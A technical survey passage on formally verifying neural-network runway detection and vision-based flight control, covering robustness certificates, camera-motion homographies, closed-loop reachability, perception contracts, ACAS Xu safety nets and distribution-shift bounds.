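Most certificates are for classifiers, where the verifier only has to show that one score stays above the others. A detector returns a variable number of boxes, each with a position and a score. It usually produces many overlapping candidates, then keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much, a step called non-maximum suppression. If two overlapping candidates score 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order and move the final box from one position to the other.

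In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) identify this step, box matching and coordinate prediction as the main obstacles. They built a detector with Lipschitz layers and found that it withstood attacks better than a standard one, including on LARD, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. But they did not constrain the part that predicts box coordinates, and they tested robustness with attacks rather than proving it. They describe certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage.

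Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, give the most relevant proofs for a landing system in *Verification for Object Detection*. Their network outputs the four coordinates of a single box, which avoids non-maximum suppression. They first use a standard verifier to find a range for each coordinate, then calculate the lowest intersection over union that a box within those ranges could have with the true box. They count the box as stable if this value is at least 0.5.

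The second step can lose a lot of precision. Suppose the true box is 100 by 50 pixels, and each side of the predicted box lies within 5 pixels of its true position. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible overlap, 3,600 square pixels, with the largest possible predicted box, 6,600. The union is at most 5,000 + 6,600 − 3,600 = 8,000, so the ratio of overlap to union is at least 3,600/8,000 = 0.45, which fails the test. But no single box has both that overlap and that size. Cohen and colleagues show that the ratio rises whenever a side moves closer to its true position, so the worst case has every side at one end of its range. Checking all 16 combinations of these endpoints gives the exact minimum, 3,600/5,000 = 0.72.

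The method was tested on 40 synthetic LARD images of approaches to one airport in Reykjavík, each reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. Both columns of results use linear relaxation for the network itself.

| Change to the image | Size | Certified with interval arithmetic for the overlap | Certified with the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, each value separately | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, each value separately | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
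| Brightness, all values together | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, all values together | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The method certified no boxes when it used interval bounds for the network instead of linear relaxation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of a grey level and a brightness change of 0.004 is one level. The brightness results are better because all the pixels must change together, which leaves far fewer altered images to cover. Cohen and colleagues found that the network was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway.

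A certified box can still cut off the runway's corners. The worst box in the example has a ratio of 0.72, which easily passes the threshold, but it lies 5 pixels inside the true box on every side, so cropping the image to it would remove all the corners.

The corner network that follows the detector needs its own certificate. Cohen and colleagues combine their results with those of Kouvaros, Leofante and others, who verified a network for aircraft pose estimation in 2023. The detector's boxes were all stable under noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the limit for the corner network was 10⁻⁸, which is therefore the limit for the pair. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is less than three millionths of a grey level. This limit assumes that the corner network's proof accounts for the crop moving when noise shifts the detector's box.

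The 2026 competition included a general object detector, a cut-down version of YOLO for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner certified 66 of 72 instances, and no verifier found a counterexample for the other six. The property requires at least one candidate box to identify the right object with enough confidence. It applies to the candidates before non-maximum suppression and doesn't rule out additional false boxes.

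Current verifiers need small images. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which deals with camera movement, reduces LARD images to 32 by 32 pixels and replaces detection with deciding whether a runway is present. At that size, a runway 6,000 metres away would be about a fifth of a pixel wide.

Smoothing can handle larger detectors. *Detection as Regression* (2020) runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median of each box coordinate. The bound for smoothed classifiers limits how far this median can move. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.58, the median stays between the 1st and 99th percentiles of that coordinate on the original image's noisy copies. If those percentiles are 4 pixels apart for the left side of the runway box, the left side of the smoothed detector's box stays within that 4-pixel range. The method still has to match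 boxes of the same object across copies, and its guarantee covers only the same tiny uniform changes in brightness.

Some certificates cover other kinds of change. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies that a detector will still output a box that sufficiently overlaps an object when an attacker adds a patch meant to hide it. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch freely, so these changes resemble dirt on the lens more closely than faint noise does. *COMMIT* (2024) calculates worst-case overlaps for detectors that combine several sensors.

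## Certificates for camera motion and closed-loop flight

The certificates in the previous section cover small brightness changes around one image. An aircraft maker would rather prove that the network finds the runway from every position on the approach, and that the aircraft therefore stays near the glide path. Both proofs need a mathematical description of the images the camera can produce, which nobody has for real scenes.

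### The missing specification

To prove that the network locates the runway in every image taken 1,000 metres from the threshold, an engineer must give the verifier a formula that describes that set of images. The formula is hard to write because the aircraft's position fixes where the runway's corners appear, but the image also depends on the sun, haze, tyre marks and the camera's sensor. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes the same difficulty for a car that has to recognise another car five metres ahead.

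The pixel-by-pixel sets of the previous section don't work for camera motion, because a set large enough to contain the view from every position would also contain pictures of pure noise, which have no right answer. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model, which can be a geometric formula, a network that generates images, or a limit on the errors of the perception system. The proof then holds for the real aircraft only if the model covers the images its camera captures.

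### How a flat runway moves in the image

A runway is nearly flat, and geometry determines how a flat surface looks from a new position. Let X be a point on the runway, in coordinates centred on the camera, and let nᵀX + d = 0 be the equation of the runway's plane. If the camera turns and moves, the same point has the new coordinates RX + t, where R is a rotation matrix and t is a shift. On the plane, −nᵀX/d equals 1, so multiplying t by it changes nothing:

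RX + t = (R − tnᵀ/d)X.

A single matrix therefore carries every point of the runway from the old view to the new one. With K, the matrix that converts directions into pixel positions, this becomes

H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

which is called a homography. If the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula holds for any scene, flat or not. In the LARD 2.0 images, a turn of 1° moves the middle of the picture by about 15 pixels.

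*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* uses this formula to bound each pixel over a range of camera positions. To get the brightness of a pixel in the new view, the method applies the inverse of H, which gives a point in the original image, and interpolates between the nearest pixels. The brightness is then a curve that depends on, say, the yaw angle. The method encloses this curve between straight line segments:

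1. Compute the brightness at sample angles, and fit segments below and above the samples.
2. Limit how far the curve could cross a segment between two samples. If the crossing J changes by at most L per degree, then between angles a and b it is at most ½(J(a) + J(b) + L(b − a)).
3. Split any interval where this limit is too loose, then move the segments outwards by the largest possible crossing plus a small tolerance.

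For example, if two samples 0.1° apart have J values of 0 and 0.01, and L is 0.5 per degree, the curve crosses the segment by at most 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

A verifier then propagates the segments through the network, much as in linear relaxation. All the segments depend on the same angle, so the verifier can account for how the pixels change together.

The study applies this to classifiers, whose correct output stays the same when the camera moves slightly. For a network that predicts runway corners, the correct output changes because the corners move in the image. The homography gives their new positions, so a developer could require each predicted corner to stay within five pixels of its new position.

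### The runway classifier

The researchers, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, trained a small residual network to tell whether a 32 by 32 pixel LARD image shows a runway. They made the task easier by leaving out images in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly but missed 26 of 187 visible runways.

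They then tried to certify images that the network had classified correctly. They succeeded for 16 per cent of them under camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 per cent under rotations of up to 1°. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds. Certifying the 7 metres it travels between two frames would take 70 such ranges in a row, even if the camera's angles and its sideways and vertical position stayed fixed.

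Part of the low share may come from the method's tolerance. The study's benchmark tests used a tolerance of 0.01, which gives every pixel at least 2.5 grey levels of slack in each direction on top of the effect of the motion. The LARD box detector in the previous section lost most of its certificates at a fifth of a grey level. If the runway test used the same tolerance, many failures could reflect sensitivity to this slack more than to camera motion. The researchers also trained the classifier without a robustness objective.

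Their results for standard benchmark networks show which motions are hardest to certify. The first six rows give the share of 100 images certified.

| Camera motion | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
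| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Average time to bound the pixels | 42 s | 1,859 s | 293 s |
| Average time to verify the network | 8 s | 41 s | 5,324 s |

Roll only rotates the picture, and developers often include rotated pictures in training. Pitch and yaw are harder because they change the perspective. The traffic-sign network has no certificates, although 178 of its runs ended at the time limit. The study gives no run time for the runway classifier, but CIFAR-10 images are also 32 by 32 pixels, so half an hour per image on a laptop is a rough guide.

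The certificate for a shifted camera also relies on the scene being flat, with nothing blocking the view. A standard 3° glide path crosses the threshold at about 15 metres, so 280 metres before the threshold the camera is about 30 metres above the runway. From there, the top of a 20-metre hangar lies on the same line of sight as a point on the ground three times as far away. If the camera moves sideways, the hangar top shifts three times as far in the image as the homography predicts.

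The method also has to fill in the pixels that enter the picture at its edges with made-up values, such as black or a mirrored part of the image. Because it builds the new view from the old image, it can't add the detail that appears in runway markings as the aircraft gets closer.

### Smoothing over camera positions

Randomised smoothing can cover camera motion if the noise is added to the camera's position instead of the image's pixels. The procedure renders the scene from many slightly different positions and returns the model's most frequent answer. Displacements along one axis add up, so the radius formula σΦ⁻¹(p) still applies and gives a distance in metres. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 metres and the most frequent answer has a probability p of 0.99, the radius is 0.23 metres.

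According to the homography study, the existing methods, by Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, need a point cloud, a set of measured three-dimensional points on the scene's surfaces. A survey of the airport could provide one, which would remove the need to assume a flat scene. The certificate would still have the usual limits of smoothing, and it would hold only if views rendered from the point cloud match real photographs, including their light and weather.

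### Proofs about the moving aircraft

Even a perfect certificate for one position doesn't show where the aircraft goes next. In a closed loop, the network's answer steers the aircraft, which changes the next image. If s is the aircraft's state and e stands for the light, weather and surroundings, one step of the loop is

next s = f(s, controller(camera(s, e))).

A closed-loop verifier starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each later time step. If none of these reachable sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe.

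Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a Cessna 208B taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. The state consists of the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A network estimates both from the image of a camera on the right wing, and the controller sets the steering angle to

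φ = −0.74 × estimated p − 0.44 × estimated θ.

If the network always overestimates p by one metre, the aircraft settles one metre to the side of the centreline, where the estimate is zero. Closed-loop analysis can thus determine where a perception error will leave the aircraft.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) replaces the camera. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images, which here were 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which are numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

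Connecting the generator to the perception network produces one network with four inputs instead of 128. The proof then has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all its states and all latent values.
3. Calculate the range of next states, and count every cell that overlaps this range as reachable.
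4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

For starting positions up to 10 metres from the centreline and heading errors up to 10°, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there. A separate calculation proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states, but it was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge, pointing outwards.

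### Images the generator cannot produce

Katz and colleagues emphasise that the proof covers only images the generator can produce. They measured the generator's coverage by calculating how far each training image was from the closest image it could produce. One generator rarely produced the centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have covered a runway without dashes, but the result would have looked just as convincing. They found the problem by inspecting the images and checking the distance measure, and used a different generator.

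They also narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. This removed 36 per cent of the latent values. Their coverage measure hardly changed, so the decision seems reasonable. But the latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so nobody can tell which runway conditions, if any, the narrower range excludes along with the flawed images.

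All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. A proof could cover images that the generator misses by establishing the steering limits for every image within some distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues propose combining this kind of variation with the generator's own in future work. The distance would have to be large enough to include every real image. Measurements can support that assumption, but the proof can't establish it.

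### Rounding errors and harder scenes

Closed-loop proofs can also fail because their reachable sets are too large. Cai and colleagues reduced this problem for the taxiing aircraft by calculating two steps at once, without rounding to whole cells in between, and by tracking how the steering depends on the state. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240.

The second example, a car that has to brake for an obstacle, shows how much rounding can weaken the analysis. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, and the controller acts 20 times a second. In the slowest row of cells, the car moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second, or 1.5 centimetres per step. But a car that starts at the edge of a cell enters the next one, and the method must then allow for it being anywhere in that cell. The analysis therefore allows the car to advance a full cell at every step and cover 60 metres in five seconds. As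 a result, the one-step method couldn't prove any starting state safe, even one where the car was almost stationary and far from the obstacle.

Calculating three steps at once left 39 per cent of the cells undecided. When Cai and colleagues slowed the controller to five actions a second, the undecided share fell to 3.5 per cent, although the car's braking got slightly worse. A landing aircraft would have the same problem with slow sideways drift, because at 1 metre per second and ten images a second it drifts only 10 centimetres per image.

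In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later decided every cell of the original problem. Their procedure searches for counterexamples by simulation, then combines reachable sets calculated forwards from the start with sets calculated backwards from a collision. The table compares results for a grid of 10,000 cells.

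| Verification | Image generator | Proved safe | Counterexample | Undecided | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GAN, grey images | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | GAN, grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | World model, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The car's limited braking causes most of the counterexamples. The car can decelerate at no more than about 7.9 metres per second squared, so in roughly 32 per cent of the grid it is too fast and too close to stop in time, whatever the network outputs.

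The world model in the last row is a new image generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as the lighting. Engineers can therefore state which conditions a proof covers, which they can't do with the GAN. On the taxiing task, the world model's images were closer to unseen simulator images than the GAN's were, but Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof. They trained and tested the model only on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

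More accurate networks can be harder to verify. For the colour images, the procedure proved 120 cells in ten hours of computing with a network whose average distance error was 0.38 metres. A larger network based on attention, the mechanism used in transformers, had an average error of 0.17 metres, but the procedure proved ten cells in the same time.

These methods are far from being able to certify a full landing. Six numbers describe an aircraft's position and orientation, and dividing the range of each into 128 parts gives 4.4 trillion cells. If each cell took a tenth of an hour, the average for the grey images, the proof would take over 400 billion hours of computing. The braking images are also only 32 by 32 pixels.

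### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids modelling images altogether. It states how far the perception system's estimate may be from the truth in each state, and engineers then prove that the aircraft is safe for all errors within these limits. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map M from each state x to a set of permitted estimates M(x), with two conditions:

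- Conformance: in every state and environment covered by the contract, the real system's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its safety requirement whichever permitted estimates it receives.

If both conditions hold, and the states covered by the contract include every state the system can reach, the real system meets the requirement.

For the taxiing aircraft, the effect of perception errors can be calculated without images. Suppose the contract allows errors of up to 1 metre in p and 2° in θ. The steering command can then be off by at most 0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62°. A constant error of this size shifts the aircraft's resting position by 1.62/0.74 = 2.2 metres. Errors that vary in the worst way have almost the same effect if the aircraft starts on the centreline and steers continuously. The aircraft therefore stays well within the 10 metres on either side.

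Li and colleagues applied the idea to an automated landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres out along a 3° glide path. Its perception system combines neural networks with conventional vision software and is far too complex for current network verifiers. Their algorithm learns a contract from simulated images and checks whether the contract is strict enough to guarantee a safe landing. If it isn't, the algorithm narrows the range of starting states or lighting conditions and tries again, until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The algorithm identified conditions under which the landing is provably safe if the contract holds, and others that could make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

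The correctness condition is proved, but the conformance condition is checked by sampling. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the share of images on which the estimate satisfies the contract. With 23,026 independent samples, the true share is at most 1 percentage point below the measured one, with 99 per cent confidence. The inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples that it uses to measure conformance. The measured conformance can therefore be too high, just as training error can be too low, and measuring it on fresh samples would solve the problem.

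A larger gap remains because the proof requires the contract to hold at every step, not only on average. If it holds on 99 per cent of images and violations are independent, the chance that it holds on all 820 images of an approach is about 1 in 3,800. A 99 per cent chance of no violation during the approach would require a violation rate of about 1 in 82,000 images. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low takes about 250,000 independent samples without a violation. The simulated images would also have to represent the real ones.

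### Correcting the estimate in flight

A contract describes the possible estimates for a known state, but in flight only the estimate is available. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract to find all the states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts as if the aircraft were in the most dangerous of them. This method changes a suspect estimate so that the controller can keep steering, whereas the consistency check in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* rejects it.

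The corrected system provably stays safe if the perception system conforms to the contract and the states can be ranked by danger, so that any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. This ranking works well for the distance to a car ahead, because braking for the shortest possible distance is also safe at longer ones. It is harder to find for sideways position, because if the aircraft might be near either edge of the runway, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

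Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars that had to stay in their lane and keep their distance, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the real perception networks, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, and the correction prevented this in 33 of them. Those 33 runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average.

In the other 12 runs, the true state was sometimes outside the method's set of possible states, so the theorem's assumption failed. A neural network had learned these sets from about 5,000 examples, and they contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of the test data. The method is useful, but its success rate of 73 per cent is far from the certainty that the theorem seems to provide.

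### Collision avoidance with five inputs

Verification is much easier if the network receives a few measured numbers instead of an image. The ACAS Xu networks introduced in the previous section take five: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Their output is a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Engineers can write a condition such as "the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of these five numbers, and the verifier can then check that the network never indicates that the way is clear.

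The Reluplex paper checked ten properties of this kind. Each property covers one decision in one region of the inputs, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the next inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined this closed loop and found encounters that end in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each instruction at once, and an intruder that flies straight. These counterexamples do not contradict the earlier proofs, because none of the properties requires the aircraft to avoid a collision over a whole encounter.

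The networks also have an exact specification, because engineers designed them to reproduce a large lookup table of recommended turns. A safety net stores the right answer for every table entry a network gets wrong, and the system checks these stored answers before using the network.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa, its counterpart for vertical manoeuvres. They compared each network with the table at every grid point.

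| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point by construction. There is no generalisation gap to estimate at these points, because the developers tested all of them.

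But real encounters fall between the points, and the system rounds each one to the nearest point. HCAS has 41 grid values for the direction of the other aircraft, about 9° apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5°. The guarantee doesn't show that the rounded answer is right for the actual encounter. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu covered continuous ranges instead of points, but only for one pair of speeds and at the moment of closest approach. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that following its advice prevents every collision.

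The saving in memory is uncertain. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB for ACAS Xu, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations. Storing one byte for the recommended action at every grid point would take only 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the safety nets themselves. They note that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, and that their sizes are not estimates for the full systems. The approach might save memory in the full systems, but this study doesn't demonstrate it.

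A runway camera can't have a safety net of this kind, because no table lists the right answer for every possible image. Even at the 8 by 16 pixels used in the taxiing study, with 256 grey levels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. The advantage of ACAS Xu also depends on other equipment measuring the five numbers. If a camera network had to supply the other aircraft's position, a proof of collision avoidance would again need a model of the camera or a contract for its errors.

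## Flight conditions that differ from the data

Every probabilistic guarantee in the previous sections assumes that the images seen in flight come from the same distribution as the data. Real flights differ from the data in weather, light, cameras and airports, which engineers call distribution shift. The theorems remain true after a shift, but they apply to the old distribution rather than the one the aircraft now encounters.

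Suppose a held-out test shows that a runway detector's true error is at most 1 per cent, but 2 per cent of operation takes place in conditions missing from the data, such as wet runways at dusk. If e is the error in familiar conditions and u the error in the missing ones, the overall error is

0.98e + 0.02u.

The test limits e, but u could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the overall error could be as high as 2.98 per cent. A tighter test would hardly help, because the overall error could still be as high as 2 per cent even if e were zero. The bounds based on training data have the same weakness. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across two distributions, so the standard generalisation bound doesn't either.

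### A bound for two distributions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound that allows for a shift. They call the distribution of the labelled data the source and the distribution met in operation the target. Let H be a class of yes-or-no classifiers with VC dimension d, for example networks that decide whether an image shows a runway. Given m unlabelled images from each distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier h in H satisfies

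target error of h ≤ source error of h + D/2 + 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

- The source error is the true error on the old distribution, which a held-out test can bound.
- D measures how different the two sets of images look to classifiers in H. For any two classifiers, one can compare how often they disagree on source images and on target images. D/2 is the largest such difference over all pairs.
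- The square root allows for estimating D from a finite number of images.
- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target image, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Leaving aside sampling error, their rate of disagreement is at most D/2 higher on target images than on source images. On a source image, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus D/2, plus the source and target errors of h*, which add up to λ.

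A developer can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If the classifier gets only 10 per cent of each set wrong, D/2 is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. A network could probably tell Google Earth renderings from camera frames even more reliably. The bound would then be useless even for a detector that works well on both kinds of image.

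The square-root term is also large. It is 9 percentage points for the brightness rule with d = 2, 100,000 images from each distribution and δ = 0.05. For d = 10⁷, reducing it to 1 point would take about 10¹⁴ images from each distribution.

The main obstacle is λ, because it includes an error on the target distribution. Estimating λ requires labelled images from operation, and a developer with enough of them could measure the detector's own target error in a held-out test and wouldn't need the bound. Without them, the developer has to assume that λ is small. This is plausible for a large class of networks, since people can find runways in both kinds of image, but enlarging the class to reduce λ also increases D and d.

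*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the difference between the correct labelling rules in the two distributions, which also depends on target labels. Other theories use different assumptions, but *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that most of these assumptions can't be tested in practice.

### Why unlabelled flight images are not enough

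*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no training method can, in general, use unlabelled flight images to avoid this problem. The paper considers three assumptions: the two sets of images look similar (small D), one classifier works on both (small λ), and the right answer for a given image never changes (covariate shift). Covariate shift is a natural assumption for runways, because the same picture has the same correct corners wherever it comes from.

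A simplified version of one of their examples uses 2,000 brightness levels. Source images have only odd-numbered levels and never show a runway, while target images have only even-numbered levels and always show one. The classifier reports a runway whenever the brightness is below some limit. Any range of levels contains almost the same share of both sets, so D is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no level occurs in both sets. But a classifier that fits the source perfectly never reports a runway, so it is wrong on every target image.

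If the target images could equally well contain no runways, a training method can't distinguish the two cases, because the labelled source images and the unlabelled target images are identical in both. Each answer is right in exactly one case, so the two target errors add up to 100 per cent. In at least one case, the method therefore has an error of at least 50 per cent with probability at least one half.

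Covariate shift, the assumption that the correct answer for a given image stays the same, isn't enough to carry a guarantee over to flight either, even when λ is small. A small D and a small λ together are enough, but the developer must still assume that λ is small. Covariate shift helps only if the same images appear in both distributions, which almost never happens with a camera.

Weighting the training images to resemble the target can also do harm. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give two examples in which D is the same and λ is small. Weighting cuts the target error from 100 per cent to nearly zero in one example and raises it from zero to nearly 100 per cent in the other.

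Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the number of images needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, most of these can be unlabelled target images, which are cheaper to collect.

### Worst-case bounds over a set of distributions

To obtain a distributionally robust bound, the developer specifies a set of distributions and bounds the highest error that any of them could produce. The bound holds in operation if the real distribution belongs to the set.

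One such set contains every distribution within a total variation distance ρ of the tested one. The worst-case error is then the tested error plus ρ, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. With ρ = 0.02, this is roughly the same as the calculation for missing conditions.

Another set contains every operating distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the tested one is at most ρ. If the tested error is p, the worst-case error is the largest q for which kl(q‖p) ≤ ρ. Suppose fog increases from 2 to 10 per cent of images and nothing else changes. The divergence is 0.084, and a tested error of 1 per cent could rise to at most 7.3 per cent. But the divergence is infinite if even one flight in a million meets a condition that had no chance of appearing in the tests, so the set excludes every distribution with such a condition.

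For an aircraft maker, the most practical set is probably the one that contains all mixtures of separately tested conditions. The error on any mixture can't exceed the error in the worst condition. Suppose a detector makes no errors on 1,000 independent images in each of 12 conditions. With 95 per cent confidence, its error is then below 0.55 per cent in all 12, and the maker doesn't need to know how often each condition occurs. This assumes that every flight image falls under one of the 12 conditions and resembles the test images for it. Tests on the original data can't confirm this assumption, nor can they determine the right value of ρ.

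### From simulator to camera

Some image problems affect runway detectors much more than others. Dario and colleagues altered 2,212 synthetic LARD test images to imitate problems with the lens, exposure, sensor and weather. A small detector was wrong on 20 per cent of the unaltered images. Its error rate rose to 29 per cent in the heaviest fog, 60.5 per cent with the strongest brightening, 62 per cent with the strongest defocus and 82 per cent with the heaviest noise.

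How a simulator draws the scene can matter too. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same settings on different combinations of the five image sources in LARD 2.0. The detector trained on all five did best on average. The one trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on those images and poorly on all the others, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to X-Plane's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on images from ArcGIS or Bing Maps worked reasonably well on images from the other, since both sources drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Google Earth Studio, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite pictures, was the best single source.

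All of these tests used simulated images. The first version of LARD also includes some real landing frames, but Dario and colleagues left them out because their detector had been trained only on synthetic images and would have needed further adaptation.

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, using a private collection of real photographs taken from an aircraft at 27 US airports. They trained detectors on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 of the airports, on 10,000 X-Plane images from 199 airports, or on both. They tested the detectors on 200 daytime and 200 night-time photographs from the other eight airports in the collection. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

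| Training images | Real photographs, day | Real photographs, night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day | 59.0 | – |
| Real and synthetic, day | 65.3 | – |
| Synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real by day, synthetic half at night | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| The same, with feature alignment | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Feature alignment adds a term to the loss that makes the network represent real and synthetic runways in similar ways. Its advantage over simple mixing is too small to mean much with 200 images from eight airports.

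Detectors trained on synthetic images did as well by day as those trained on real ones. This result is encouraging but easy to overstate, because the synthetic set had ten times as many images and airports, and all the detectors had first trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. Training on X-Plane images still worked surprisingly well on real photographs, given how badly it transferred to other simulators in LARD 2.0. Tests between simulators may therefore be a poor guide to performance with a camera, although the two studies used different detectors and images.

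The score of the detector trained on real daytime images fell from 58.6 in daytime to 15.2 at night, a condition missing from its training data. No test on daytime images could have predicted the size of the drop. Training on synthetic night images recovered most of the loss, although the score stayed well below the daytime one. The developers could add these images because they knew the training data lacked night conditions.

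### Representative images and the listed parameters

Developers commonly check a dataset against the parameters listed in the ODD. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for the landing system. The method translates the operating conditions into geometric quantities measurable in an image and into visual elements that people use to recognise a runway.

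A check like this can find gaps. When Dario and colleagues applied their definition of the approach cone to 12,212 LARD training images, only 7,868 were inside it. But passing the check doesn't show that the images are representative.

LARD 2.0 provides good evidence that a detector can do poorly because of differences that pose and weather parameters don't describe. Its five image sources share the same aircraft poses, airports and clear weather, so checking those parameters would hardly distinguish them. Yet a detector trained only on X-Plane images did poorly on the other four sources, which differed in textures, lighting and rendering. On a real runway, details missing from the parameters could include tyre rubber, standing water or fresh paint.

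Even if the dataset matches operation on each listed parameter, it may not match on their combinations. Suppose half of all approach images are hazy and half show a distant runway, both in the dataset and in operation. If haze and distance are independent in operation, a quarter of operational images show a distant runway in haze. The dataset might contain no such images, even though each parameter's distribution matches exactly, because all its hazy images show a close runway. With ten yes-or-no parameters, there are 1,024 combinations to check.

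A dataset can also cover the right range of poses without matching how often each occurs in flight. Bougacha and colleagues drew poses evenly within their limits, with roll angles up to 30° in the farthest segment, whereas ordinary approaches cluster around the glide path with the wings nearly level. Their generator can render recorded flight tracks, which would give a more realistic mix.

A developer can estimate the share of approaches with conditions missing from the dataset by flying. If experts examine n independent approaches and find nothing that the dataset lacks, the rule of three limits that share to 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 approaches. The experts would also have to recognise every difference that affects the network, and they might easily overlook the kind of texture that made the X-Plane detector fail.

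### Learning to recognise unfamiliar images

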